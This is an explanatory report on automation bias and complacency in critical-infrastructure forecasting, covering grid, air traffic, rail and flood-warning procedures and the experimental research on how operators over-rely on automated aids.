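# Automation bias in critical-infrastructure forecasting

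## Automated forecasts and the people who act on them

Power grids, transport networks and disaster-warning services rely on automated forecasts, which are predictions of demand, weather, flow, position or hazard that a physical, statistical or machine-learning model produces without human judgement. The operator is the person who receives a forecast and acts on it or passes it on, such as a grid dispatcher, an air traffic controller or a duty meteorologist. Operators often receive the forecast through a decision aid, software that turns it into an alert, a ranking or a recommended action.

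Operators have to check forecasts as well as use them. They can fall into automation bias, giving an automated output more weight than it deserves against other evidence, or complacency, checking a system less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. The damage either can do depends on how a forecast reaches the operator and what the operator can still change by then.

### Electricity: which plants to start

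Large power stations can take hours to start, so someone has to commit them before the demand arrives. Papavasiliou's *Unit Commitment* puts this decision 24 to 36 hours ahead of real time. Hobbs, Jitprapaikulsarn and colleagues (1999), in *Analysis of the value for unit commitment of improved load forecasts*, simulated the errors of a neural-network system already in use and traced their effects on plant schedules. Forecasts that were too low led to purchases of expensive peaking or spot-market power, and forecasts that were too high added costs by leaving too much capacity running.

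The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, publishes its control-room procedures, so the steps from forecast to decision are easy to follow. ERCOT uses the current weather forecast for each zone of its territory to forecast demand for each of the next 168 hours. Under its *Power Operations Bulletin # 2003* (2025), a control-room operator reviews several competing load forecasts and selects one for the next day. If the forecasts differ widely and the operator is unsure which is right, the operator calls the load forecasting group.

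Software uses the selected forecast in a study that it runs for the next day and then again every hour. According to ERCOT's *Security Constrained Unit Commitment* (2025), the study must find enough capacity to meet forecast demand, given forecast wind and solar output and the planned capacity of other plants. It must also manage congestion on the lines and keep reserves against forecast errors and breakdowns. If the existing plans fall short, the software recommends more plants to start.

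ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2035* (2026), in force since 1 September 2026, sets out what the operator does with that list. In the day-ahead study, the operator checks whether the load forecast is reasonable for each hour, whether each recommendation to start a plant is valid, and how long the plant needs to start. If a later study will still leave enough time to start the plant, and no reliability problem requires a decision now, the operator removes the plant from the list. The operator must enter a reason for either decision, such as "Voltage support" or "Evaluate later", or a message window interrupts the approval. The hourly study starts at three minutes past the hour and the operator must approve it by ten minutes to the next, which leaves 47 minutes for both the computer run and the human review.

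### Aircraft conflicts and late trains

Air traffic controllers have only minutes to act on a forecast conflict. *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)*, a page on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, groups conflict warnings by how far ahead they forecast. Short-term alerts cover the next one or two minutes, usually assuming that each aircraft holds its present track, and serve as a safety net. The tactical tool forecasts up to five to eight minutes ahead, and controllers use it to check the clearances they have given. Planning tools use flight plans to forecast 20 to 30 minutes ahead.

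In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has en-route controllers use a decision aid that predicts each aircraft's path from flight plans, forecast winds, aircraft performance and tracking data, then compares the paths. Angle of Attack's *Aircraft Conflict*, which reproduces the FAA's glossary, lists a red alert for a predicted separation of 5 nautical miles or less and a yellow alert for 5 to about 12. Under the FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, controllers must evaluate each alert and act as early as practical, and they can try out a new route in the software before clearing an aircraft to fly it. If wind forecasts are missing, controllers keep using the tool "with appropriate recognition that alert and trajectory data may be affected" and decide for themselves how much allowance to make.

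The absence of an alert is also a forecast. SKYbrary tells controllers that when the tactical tool shows no warning, no potential conflict exists at that time. The same page cautions against over-reliance, because versions that use only surveillance data are unreliable for climbing or descending aircraft whose ground speed may change by more than 100 knots. A controller who trusts the first statement has little reason to look for those aircraft.

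Germany's rail infrastructure company, DB InfraGO, is piloting a comparable assistant for trains, described in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025). The program takes a snapshot of the timetable, train positions and track closures. It then searches for up to 60 seconds for the train order, routes and speeds that minimise delay at passenger stops, and discards any result that is not provably within 10% of the best possible one. The dispatcher sees the trains involved, the place and the time left to act in a separate window, and has to find the same trains in the main control system. If the advice looks reasonable, the dispatcher phones a signal setter, who carries it out. Zieger and Richta report that recommendations go unused because of this procedure, especially in stressful periods with many conflicts, when the company most wants to help.

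Richta (2025) reports how often dispatchers followed recommendations on the order in which trains should merge around Frankfurt. They followed 7,183 recommendations and did not follow 3,048, an acceptance rate of about 70%. Trains that ran as recommended improved their position by about 100 seconds on average, though results varied widely. The counts do not show how many of the acceptances or refusals were mistakes.

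### Rivers and storms

Forecasters at the River Forecast Centers of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, divide the flow at a point on a river into groundwater, runoff from the land and water arriving from upstream. A National Weather Service timetable for one centre shows that staff use their judgement both before and after the river model runs. At 7:15 in the morning they take the national rainfall forecast, adjust it for local conditions and send it to the model. They issue the official river forecast between 8 and 9, and the cycle repeats every six hours. They issue no updates between 10 at night and 6 in the morning unless the rain warrants longer hours.

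Storm warnings pass through several people. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General (2026), reviewing the flash flood that struck central Texas on 4 July 2025, lists the public, governments, emergency managers and the media as relying on the National Weather Service. The timeline in E&E News' *Texas flood forecasts were accurate. It wasn't enough to save lives* starts with a flood watch at 1:18 p.m. on 3 July. The first flash flood warning, for Bandera County, followed at 11:41 p.m. A warning for Bandera and Kerr counties at 1:14 a.m. carried a tag for considerable damage, which set off alerts on mobile phones. The river near Kerrville rose 26 feet in less than an hour. Meteorologists judged the warnings timely, according to Scientific American's *Texas Flood Forecasts Were Accurate but Not Sufficient to Save Lives* (2025), but few people were listening at that hour. The duty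 meteorologist and the county official who gets the warning are both operators in this chain, and an accurate forecast can fail to lead to action at any step after the first.

### Kinds of forecast

A point forecast gives one value, such as a 5 p.m. demand of 70,000 megawatts. A probabilistic forecast gives the chances of several outcomes. It is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

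Grid operators need more than a point forecast of demand because a shortfall rarely costs the same as a surplus. Let *s* be the cost of falling one megawatt short and *e* the cost of one megawatt too many. Expected cost is lowest when the operator commits enough capacity to cover demand with probability *s*/(*s* + *e*). If a shortfall costs 39 times as much as a surplus, that probability is 39/40, so the operator should plan for the 97.5th percentile of demand and expect to have capacity left over on most days. A point forecast does not include that percentile, and operators who have it can still choose to plan for a different one. The California grid operator CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) records that adjustments to the plant-commitment run aimed at the 97.5th percentile of uncertainty in net load (demand minus wind and solar output) on only 4% of days.

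Forecasts also differ in how the model works. Numerical weather prediction starts from current observations and uses physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. A machine-learning model finds patterns in past records and applies them to current inputs. Many working systems combine methods. DB InfraGO's assistant uses machine learning only for hints that speed up a conventional optimisation. Zieger and Richta ruled out machine learning for the core because it is hard to explain why such a model chose a solution or to prove that the solution is the best one, and the company has a duty to treat all train operators alike.

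Physical models go wrong when the observations are poor or the equations leave something out. Machine-learning models are particularly weak in situations unlike their training data. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI systems in infrastructure can handle uncertainty that past data can represent but struggle with cascading failures and truly new situations.

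### Advice and default action

Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four ways to divide control between people and automated systems. With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot proceed until a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, it proceeds unless a person stops it. Fully automated systems run without routine intervention, which suits jobs such as balancing load within milliseconds. With a human *in command*, people set the system's goals and limits. The difference between approval and veto matters most in practice because it determines what happens when the operator does nothing.

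In practice, that distinction is less clear. ERCOT's hourly study needs approval, so a human is in the loop, but each recommended plant is already marked "Commit", and the operator has to clear that entry to stop the plant from starting. ERCOT partly offsets this default by requiring a reason for either choice. On German railways, the arrangement varies by place. Where no dispatcher monitors the line, Richta's plan sends advice directly to the signal setter, which removes one of two human checks. In May 2026, Deutsche Bahn's *Reisendeninformation* (2026) listed a plan to compare automatic and manual forecasts of train delays and to pilot automatic overwriting. The overwriting seems likely to apply to manual entries, in which case software would replace forecasts made by people.

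Time limits human oversight. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, use the term "last time to decide" for the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a plant needs six hours to start and the grid needs it at 5 p.m., the last time to decide is 11 a.m. A forecast that arrives at 10:50 leaves ten minutes for oversight, whatever approval the rules require.

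### What oversight consists of

Legal definitions aside, human oversight is a person's ability and duty to notice a wrong output, judge it, override it and answer for the result. An operator can manage one of these four tasks and fail at the next.

*Noticing* means seeing that something may be wrong, as when the Texas operator finds an implausible value for one hour of the load forecast. If the error is in the forecast itself, no alert prompts anyone to notice it.

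*Judging* means deciding whether the forecast or the suspicion is wrong. That takes independent evidence from a second model, a specialist, or local knowledge. In an example from the passenger magazine Signal (2025), rail controllers who know that a train has a door fault can add ten minutes to its predicted delay.

*Overriding* means replacing, adjusting or disregarding the output in time. An override can fail for mechanical reasons. For example, ERCOT has operators compare two displays after each approval, because instructions to start plants that they thought they had blanked out may have been sent anyway.

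People can answer for the result only if there is a record of who decided what and why. ERCOT has backed a rule change that requires its operations staff to explain why they chose a particular load forecast model.

Mussi and colleagues, some of whom work for grid, rail and air traffic companies, consider it an open question whether, and how far, such oversight is feasible.

### The argument to test

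There is a widely held worry about all this, and it breaks down into four premises and a conclusion.

1. **People accept forecasts more than accuracy warrants.** Records in which operators reject good forecasts at least as readily as they accept bad ones would count against this.
2. **Reliance reduces checking.** It would count against this if operators who lean heavily on a forecast inspected the underlying data as often as those who do not.
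3. **Reliance wears away the skill needed to check.** The contrary evidence would be operators who, after years with automated forecasts, do as well without them as they did before.
4. **Forecasts fail most in rare, severe events.** Error records that look no worse on extreme days than on ordinary ones would tell against this.

Therefore oversight is weakest where it is most needed.

In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), Marot, Rozier and colleagues at RTE, the French transmission grid company, fear that persuasive recommendations would lead control-room staff to rely too heavily on a system and gradually lose their expertise, with potentially catastrophic consequences when it fails. They base this warning on an analogy with older work on automation. They could hardly have observed the problem in grid operators, who by their own account had few decision aids at the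 time.

Even if all four premises hold, they don't fully establish the conclusion. A forecast can be least accurate in a severe storm and still be more accurate than the operator's own judgement, which, as Sharma and Pursiainen point out, also deteriorates under stress and information overload. In that case, deferring to the forecast is the right choice. Operators may also check forecasts more carefully when they expect trouble. River Forecast Centers extend their hours for heavy rain, and ERCOT notifies its control room two days ahead, with revised reserve quantities, when it expects forecasts to be unusually variable. Such measures could reverse the conclusion for expected storms, but they do much less for storms the forecast misses, because the forecast usually triggers the extra attention.

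## Automation bias and the errors it causes

The first premise, that people accept forecasts more than their accuracy warrants, is a claim about automation bias. Psychologists who studied airline cockpits introduced the term in the 1990s. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) uses the term for errors that arise when people treat an automated cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they take the machine's answer instead of looking for themselves.

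An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not report it. For example, a duty meteorologist might not issue a warning because no alert appeared, even though the rain gauges show a downpour. A commission error is acting on a wrong output despite available evidence against it. For example, a grid dispatcher might start a power station on the software's advice even though current demand readings show no need for it.

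### When following a forecast is a bias

Automation bias means giving an output more weight than it deserves, so identifying it requires a standard for how much weight is deserved. Suppose a river forecast is right on 95 days out of 100. One evening it predicts that the river will stay below flood level. The upstream gauges look normal, so the forecaster accepts the prediction, but the river floods. The forecaster was wrong but not biased, because the chance of an error was 5% on the evidence available.

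Suppose a forecast has a 95% chance of being right, and then an upstream gauge reads far above what the forecast implies. If such readings occur on 60% of the days when the forecast is wrong and 2% of the days when it is right, they are 30 times as likely when it is wrong. The odds of an error were 1 to 19 before the reading. Multiplying by 30 gives odds of 30 to 19, or a 61% chance of an error. A forecaster who sees this reading and still treats the forecast as 95% likely to be right is giving the forecast too much weight, which is automation bias even if the river does not flood.

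The contradicting evidence has to be strong enough to outweigh the forecast, though. If the gauge is unreliable and such readings are only ten times as likely when the forecast is wrong as when it is right, the chance that the forecast is wrong is about 34%, so it is still probably right. A cautious forecaster might issue a warning anyway because a missed flood does more harm than a false alarm.

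Misreading a machine's setting is a simple error, different from preferring the machine's advice to better evidence. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recounts the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilots apparently wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. They misread the setting "-33", which meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute in the mode the flight computer was in, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

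Anchoring is harder to separate from automation bias. People anchor when they fail to move far enough from the first number they see, whether it comes from a colleague or a computer. Researchers can rule this out by having people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Anyone who then switches from a correct answer to the machine's wrong one is not anchored on the machine's number. Researchers can test for deference to authority, or to advice in general, by presenting the same recommendation as a human expert's. If people follow it just as often, knowing that it came from a machine has little effect on their choice.

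### The founding experiments

Mosier and colleagues (1998) had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. In one, the system reported an engine fire that the other indicators did not confirm. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. Some justified the decision by recalling several confirming signs that had not been present. Mosier calls this phantom memory, and suggests that experience can make it worse because experienced pilots see what they expect to see.

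The researchers also made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable on their own double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This could be because careful pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check the automation.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested whether people would miss just as many problems without automation by giving only some participants an automated aid. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told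 them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always accurate.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65%), and only one student followed none.

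The students without the aid outperformed the others only on the events on which the aid failed, a limit the abstract of the published paper omits. Skitka gives average scores for all 100 events and for the 88 on which the aid worked, and the middle row below is the difference between them.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
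| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid was therefore worth having if all mistakes were equally harmful. The students gained about 11 correct responses where it worked and lost about 6 where it failed. If a mistake on one of the 12 failures is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the students would have done better without the aid. That margin is small for a flood service, where one missed flash flood can do more harm than many small errors.

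In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published another experiment, testing whether a second person helps. They had 144 students fly the same kind of simulation, 48 alone and the rest in 48 pairs. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either count. If each member of a pair had missed 31% of the events independently, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time, so the second person was not working as an independent check. One reason may be that the co-pilots also had up to 75 multiplication problems to solve. Skitka mentions a parallel simulation in which pairs of real pilots also showed automation bias, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

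The researchers also tested remedies in the same experiment. They told one group that they could check the aid's instructions, and another that they must. They told a third group to check and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, the groups followed 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, respectively, and only the explanation made a statistically significant difference. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction did not help.

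None of these measures reduced omission errors. The "Verify" prompt was attached to a message, so it could not help when there was no message. The Texas grid operator's rule that staff give a reason beside each recommended plant has the same limit, because a plant that the software should have recommended but didn't is not on the list.

### Why people defer

Researchers usually offer three psychological explanations for automation bias: people want to save effort, they believe the machine is better than they are, and they feel it shares the responsibility. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a system's technical design and the organisation around it also matter.

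The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. Control-room and cockpit software can similarly make checking take more effort. Mosier complains that designers simplify displays by hiding the data pilots would need to retrace what the system has done.

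But the wish to save effort leads people to defer to software only where accepting its output is the easy option. German train dispatchers have to do more work to follow their assistant's advice than to ignore it, so this wish would lead them to rely on it too little. In Texas, the software has already marked each recommended plant "Commit", so the same wish would lead to too much reliance.

The evidence is more mixed for another explanation, that people believe the machine is superior. In the 1999 experiment, students who thought the aid made them more accurate committed more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.59 for commission errors. Yet on average the students underestimated the aid. They thought it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when it actually did so 94% of the time. All of them also correctly recalled that the gauges were accurate,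 so they are very unlikely to have believed that the aid was better than the gauges. They may have believed that it was better than their own attempts to watch the gauges while steering with a joystick.

Students who estimated that the aid gave more wrong instructions also followed fewer of them, according to Skitka's table of correlations. In the text, Skitka interprets the same figures the opposite way, which looks like a slip.

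Skitka then asked whether people see the contrary evidence and dismiss it, or never look at it. She gave students written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and told them how reliable each source was. In the first scenario, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other failing. Scores ran from −1, for always following the gauges, to +1, for always following the computer. The averages were 0.01 for the aircraft, −0.01 for a similar scenario about a car and 0.04 for one about a nuclear power station. In the aircraft scenario, most students followed whichever source was more reliable.

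She concluded that commission errors come mainly from not looking. This fits the students better than it fits the pilots, who remembered looking at evidence that did not exist. Reading two percentages on a page is also much easier than noticing a gauge during a flight. Still, people seem able to use contrary evidence when it is put in front of them, which is encouraging for control-room designers. The averages also hide differences among the students. In the aircraft scenario, scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer.

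In the car and power-station scenarios, students showed a different tendency, a preference for action. When the computer indicated that the reactor should be shut down and the gauges did not, students leaned towards the computer, with an average score of 0.36. When the gauges indicated a shutdown and the computer did not, they leaned about as much towards the gauges (−0.38). In the flight simulations, the aid's wrong instructions had always been to act, so some of the commission errors may have come from a readiness to act on any alarm. A preference for action would make someone less likely to go along with a forecast of no flood, so it would not explain why people do.

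The largest correlation in the 1999 experiment, 0.66, was for shared responsibility. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions. This analysis included only 39 students, who answered the questionnaire after the flights and so may have been explaining their errors to themselves. The results for pairs point in the same direction. Skitka cites earlier research in which people made more than twice as many errors on a watch-keeping task in groups of three as alone.

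Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that organisations have to explicitly assign particular oversight tasks to particular people. In the experiment with student pairs, the researchers made both members responsible for monitoring everything, so they did not test whether a second person would have helped if one had monitored the gauges and the other the map.

### Advice from newer AI systems

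The early experiments used scripted aids, but Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. Its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. They also report that a user's first experiences with a system strongly shape later behaviour. In the labelling experiment, people with more favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer of its mistakes.

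Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured automation bias in a way close to this report's definition. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to answer, then saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change the answer. The researchers counted automation bias only when a cadet switched to wrong AI advice and the picture held enough information to check it. This happened in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% among 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

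Those percentages probably understate how often wrong advice misled people. Judging by the number of trials, they are percentages of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in about half of those rounds. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice would roughly double both figures.

The gap between the groups is difficult to interpret. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may help, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also far better at the task. In practice rounds, with no time limit and a clear picture, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, against 52% for the public. With two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Some of what the researchers counted as automation bias in the public may therefore have been sensible.

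The experiment also tested whether people defer to advice in general by comparing AI advice with human advice. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice. For the matched public the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Conditions did differ significantly in the full survey of 9,000 adults from which the public group came, so people may be somewhat more willing to follow machines, but this effect looks small next to their willingness to follow any advice. The cadets responded more to the adviser's described quality than to whether it was a human or an AI. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing.

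*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, found that automation bias in its purest form occurred about 7% of the time, though the advice improved performance overall. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but there may have been too few cases to detect an effect, and the errors may have been more severe. Time pressure seems to affect pilots more. When Mosier and others gave pilots conflicting information, the pilots took longer and double-checked more. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses.

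Explaining a system's output does not necessarily prevent automation bias. Romeo and Conti reviewed automation bias and explainable AI in *AI & Society* in 2025. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary of the review, the most effective designs get people to engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

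The river example suggests why. An explanation of why the model predicts low water can expose a mistake if the forecaster knows enough to spot it. Otherwise, the explanation gives reasons for the forecast but doesn't add evidence as a gauge reading would, and it may leave the forecaster feeling that they have already checked the forecast.

### Do the experiments exaggerate?

Much of this evidence comes from students doing artificial tasks in which researchers had planted errors. Trained operators with real responsibilities may do better.

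The pilots are the best reply to the point about students, because they were professionals who had been reminded what else to look for, and almost all of them still shut down the engine. But they were in a simulator, facing an alarm that called for immediate action, so this one event is weak evidence of how often meteorologists accept a bad rainfall forecast.

Planted errors could distort the results in either direction. Participants who know that the aid will sometimes fail may be more suspicious than they would be at work. The aid in the 1999 experiment failed on 12 of 100 events, which is a lot for a system that people use every day. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. On that evidence, the student experiments could understate the problem for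 very reliable forecasts.

The error rates differ widely between experiments. Across the 1999 and 2000 experiments, students with the flight aid made errors on 31% to 65% of its failures. The cadets switched to wrong advice in only about 8% of cases, even after the rough doubling described above, and the rate in the pathology experiment was about 7%. Part of the reason must be that the students had several tasks at once. Another likely reason is that the cadets had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. The students did not, and the aid often drew their attention to an event before they had noticed it.

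Most infrastructure operators are closer to the students in this respect. The Texas operator starts from a list of recommended plants, and the German dispatcher from a proposed train order. River forecasters start from a national rainfall forecast, but they then adjust it, which at least requires them to form a view. If the order of judgement matters this much, control rooms may have higher rates than the newer experiments found. This is only a guess, because no experiment here varied the order alone.

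The experiments have two weaknesses as support for the first premise. In the flight simulations, participants could check the aid against instruments that were always right, but operators can check a forecast of tomorrow's demand only against other fallible evidence. This makes it much harder for operators to know how much weight the forecast deserves, and for researchers to show that operators gave it too much. Researchers also designed the early experiments almost entirely to measure how often people followed deliberately wrong outputs, not how often they rejected good advice, so the results can show that over-reliance occurs but not that it is the more common mistake.

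The experiments therefore support only a weaker form of the first premise. Students, pilots, cadets and members of the public have all followed wrong automated outputs when better evidence was within reach, often enough that no operator should assume they are immune. But the experiments do not establish that people accept forecasts too readily on balance. That would require records of real forecasts, including both the good ones that operators rejected and the bad ones they accepted.

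## Complacency and the checking of reliable systems

The river forecaster who saw a high gauge reading and trusted the forecast as much as before was showing automation bias. A forecaster who never looks at the gauge has no reading to weigh, but is complacent if the forecast's failure rate and the stakes warranted a look.

Rarely checking a system is therefore not complacent in itself. People don't usually redo a calculator's sums by hand, and they have no need to. The second premise, that reliance reduces checking, could be true even if nobody were complacent, because some of the checks people drop may not have been worth making.

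Operators have to check systems that usually work. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, recall an irony that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983. Designers introduce automatic control because it does a job more reliably or cheaply than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working.

### Steady reliability and competing tasks

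Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced the first experimental evidence that automation with constant reliability makes people worse at catching its failures. Forty people flew a simple computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions, steering and managing the fuel by hand while software monitored the engines for faults. The software missed some faults, which participants were supposed to catch. Its detection rate stayed at about 88% or about 56% for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

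Participants with the steady software caught roughly a third of the faults it missed, compared with roughly 80% for those with the changeable software. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

The researchers also tested people who only had to watch for faults, with no steering or fuel to manage. These participants caught the software's failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was steady or not. So steady reliability alone was not enough to make people miss failures; they also had to be busy with other tasks.

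Control-room staff nearly always have other tasks, and a good forecasting system performs steadily for months, which makes their situation closer to that of the participants who did badly. But the simulated faults came many times an hour, while an operator may wait weeks for a serious forecast error, so the detection rates themselves should not be applied to a control room.

### Where the attention goes

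Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, a psychologist in Berlin, reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They argue that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention plays the central part in both.

In their account, an operator has several jobs and too little attention for all of them. Manual jobs soon go wrong when neglected, but automated ones usually keep running, so the operator shifts attention towards the manual work. The size of the shift depends on the person, the workload and the system, including the system's past reliability and consistency.

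If an operator checks the automation less and it keeps working, the operator saves effort with no bad consequences. This encourages the operator to check even less. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, liken this process to "learned carelessness". A failure lowers the operator's trust and prompts more checks only if the operator notices it.

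Operators can also look straight at something and fail to notice it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens found in 2007 that pilots in a simulator looked at the indicator for the flight computer's mode and still made errors about which mode it was in. An operator who has checked the same reading dozens of times and always found it normal can keep opening it out of habit but stop comparing it with anything.

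Complacency and automation bias are hard to tell apart in practice. An operator who opened the contrary data and still followed the forecast appears to have weighed the evidence and dismissed it, but may never have taken it in.

### What students checked, and what they took in

Manzey's group simulated the life-support system of a space capsule, with faults in the oxygen and nitrogen supply. When a fault set off the alarm, the participant had to find the cause and order the right repair. Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it and then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer logged every check. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to a "communication link" icon.

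In the first experiment, 56 engineering students worked in four groups of 14. One group had no aid. The other three groups each had an aid that diagnosed the fault, but the aids differed in how much they did after the diagnosis. All three aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours and then gave a wrong diagnosis. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

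| What the aid did | Average time to order the right repair | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave a diagnosis | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Also recommended actions | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Also carried out the actions once approved | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 |

Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed that last fault correctly, so it was not especially difficult. Of the 42 with an aid, 18 got it wrong. On the other faults, students with an aid were correct nearly 100% of the time, compared with about 91% for students working alone.

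The checking data support the second premise less than the errors do. Manzey and colleagues worked out in advance which readings a student needed to confirm each diagnosis. Students opened 93.5% of these on average, with no significant decline over the two hours. They did stop opening useful but nonessential readings, which the researchers regard as an efficient way to save effort.

The degree of automation mattered only when checking took a lot of work. To check the most complex faults, students had to try control actions as well as open readings, because two different faults could look alike. Students whose aid did everything tended to skip those actions. Theirs was also the only aid that carried out repairs, so only they were out of the habit of operating the controls. When the aids were removed at the end, these students had become slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level steady by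 hand, while the other aided groups had improved.

The number of students who followed the wrong diagnosis did not rise significantly with more automation, but with groups of 14 the experiment could have missed quite a large difference. Other results are mixed. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft and found that wrong information did more harm when the aid recommended an action as well as identifying where the ice was. Lorenz and others (2002), using a similar capsule simulation, found that people checked more with an aid that acted on its own unless they vetoed it. That aid waited for a fixed time before acting, so participants gained nothing by accepting its diagnosis quickly. Operators might therefore check more if they have a fixed period for review than if they have to click "approve", but the groups in that experiment were under different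 time pressure, which makes the result hard to interpret.

More surprisingly, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The other seven had skipped at least one of those readings.

Students who caught the error spent noticeably longer on each reading than before, presumably because they saw that something didn't fit. Those who missed it kept to their usual pace. If they had noticed the conflict and decided to trust the aid, they would probably have slowed down too.

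### Trust after a failure

The second experiment tested this explanation and looked at how experience changes reliance. It involved 88 students, who all used the most automated aid. Half saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before it failed at the end of the session.

Trust in the aid changed much as the attentional account predicts. Students who had not seen a failure trusted the aid more over the first three half-hour blocks, then much less when it failed. Those who saw an early failure lost trust at once and regained it slowly. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the single wrong one.

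Students who had seen an early failure checked more thoroughly, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings compared with 92.0% for the others, and they kept this up even as their trust recovered. At the end, two of the 44 who had seen a failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. These results are part of the case for training operators on planted failures.

A longer run of correct diagnoses, however, had no significant effect. Six students followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and five did so after 20. Checking also did not decline significantly from block to block. The experiment therefore supports the attentional account's claim that a failure makes people more careful, but gives little support to its claim that every success makes them a bit less careful. Two hours may be too short to detect such a decline, and the researchers point out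 that these effects usually take months or years to develop at work.

Immediately after each student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the student had seen. Of the 11 who had followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Another four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Three of these said the nitrogen flow had been standard, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. The last one knew about all the contrary evidence but followed the aid anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 who had caught the error, only four failed to recall everything they had checked.

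These false memories resemble those of the airline pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that were not there. There were only four students, and some may have seen the low flow but later remembered it as normal because they had accepted the diagnosis. But the unchanged pace in the first experiment also suggests that people looked without taking in what they saw. Given both experiments, it is risky to treat a record of completed checks as proof of oversight.

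### Missing a fault does not prove complacency

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people monitor machines, agreed that operators miss failures but argued that this does not show they are complacent. An operator with five displays to watch cannot look at all of them at once. Even the best possible schedule for checking them leaves gaps between looks at each display, and the operator will miss a fault that appears and disappears within a gap.

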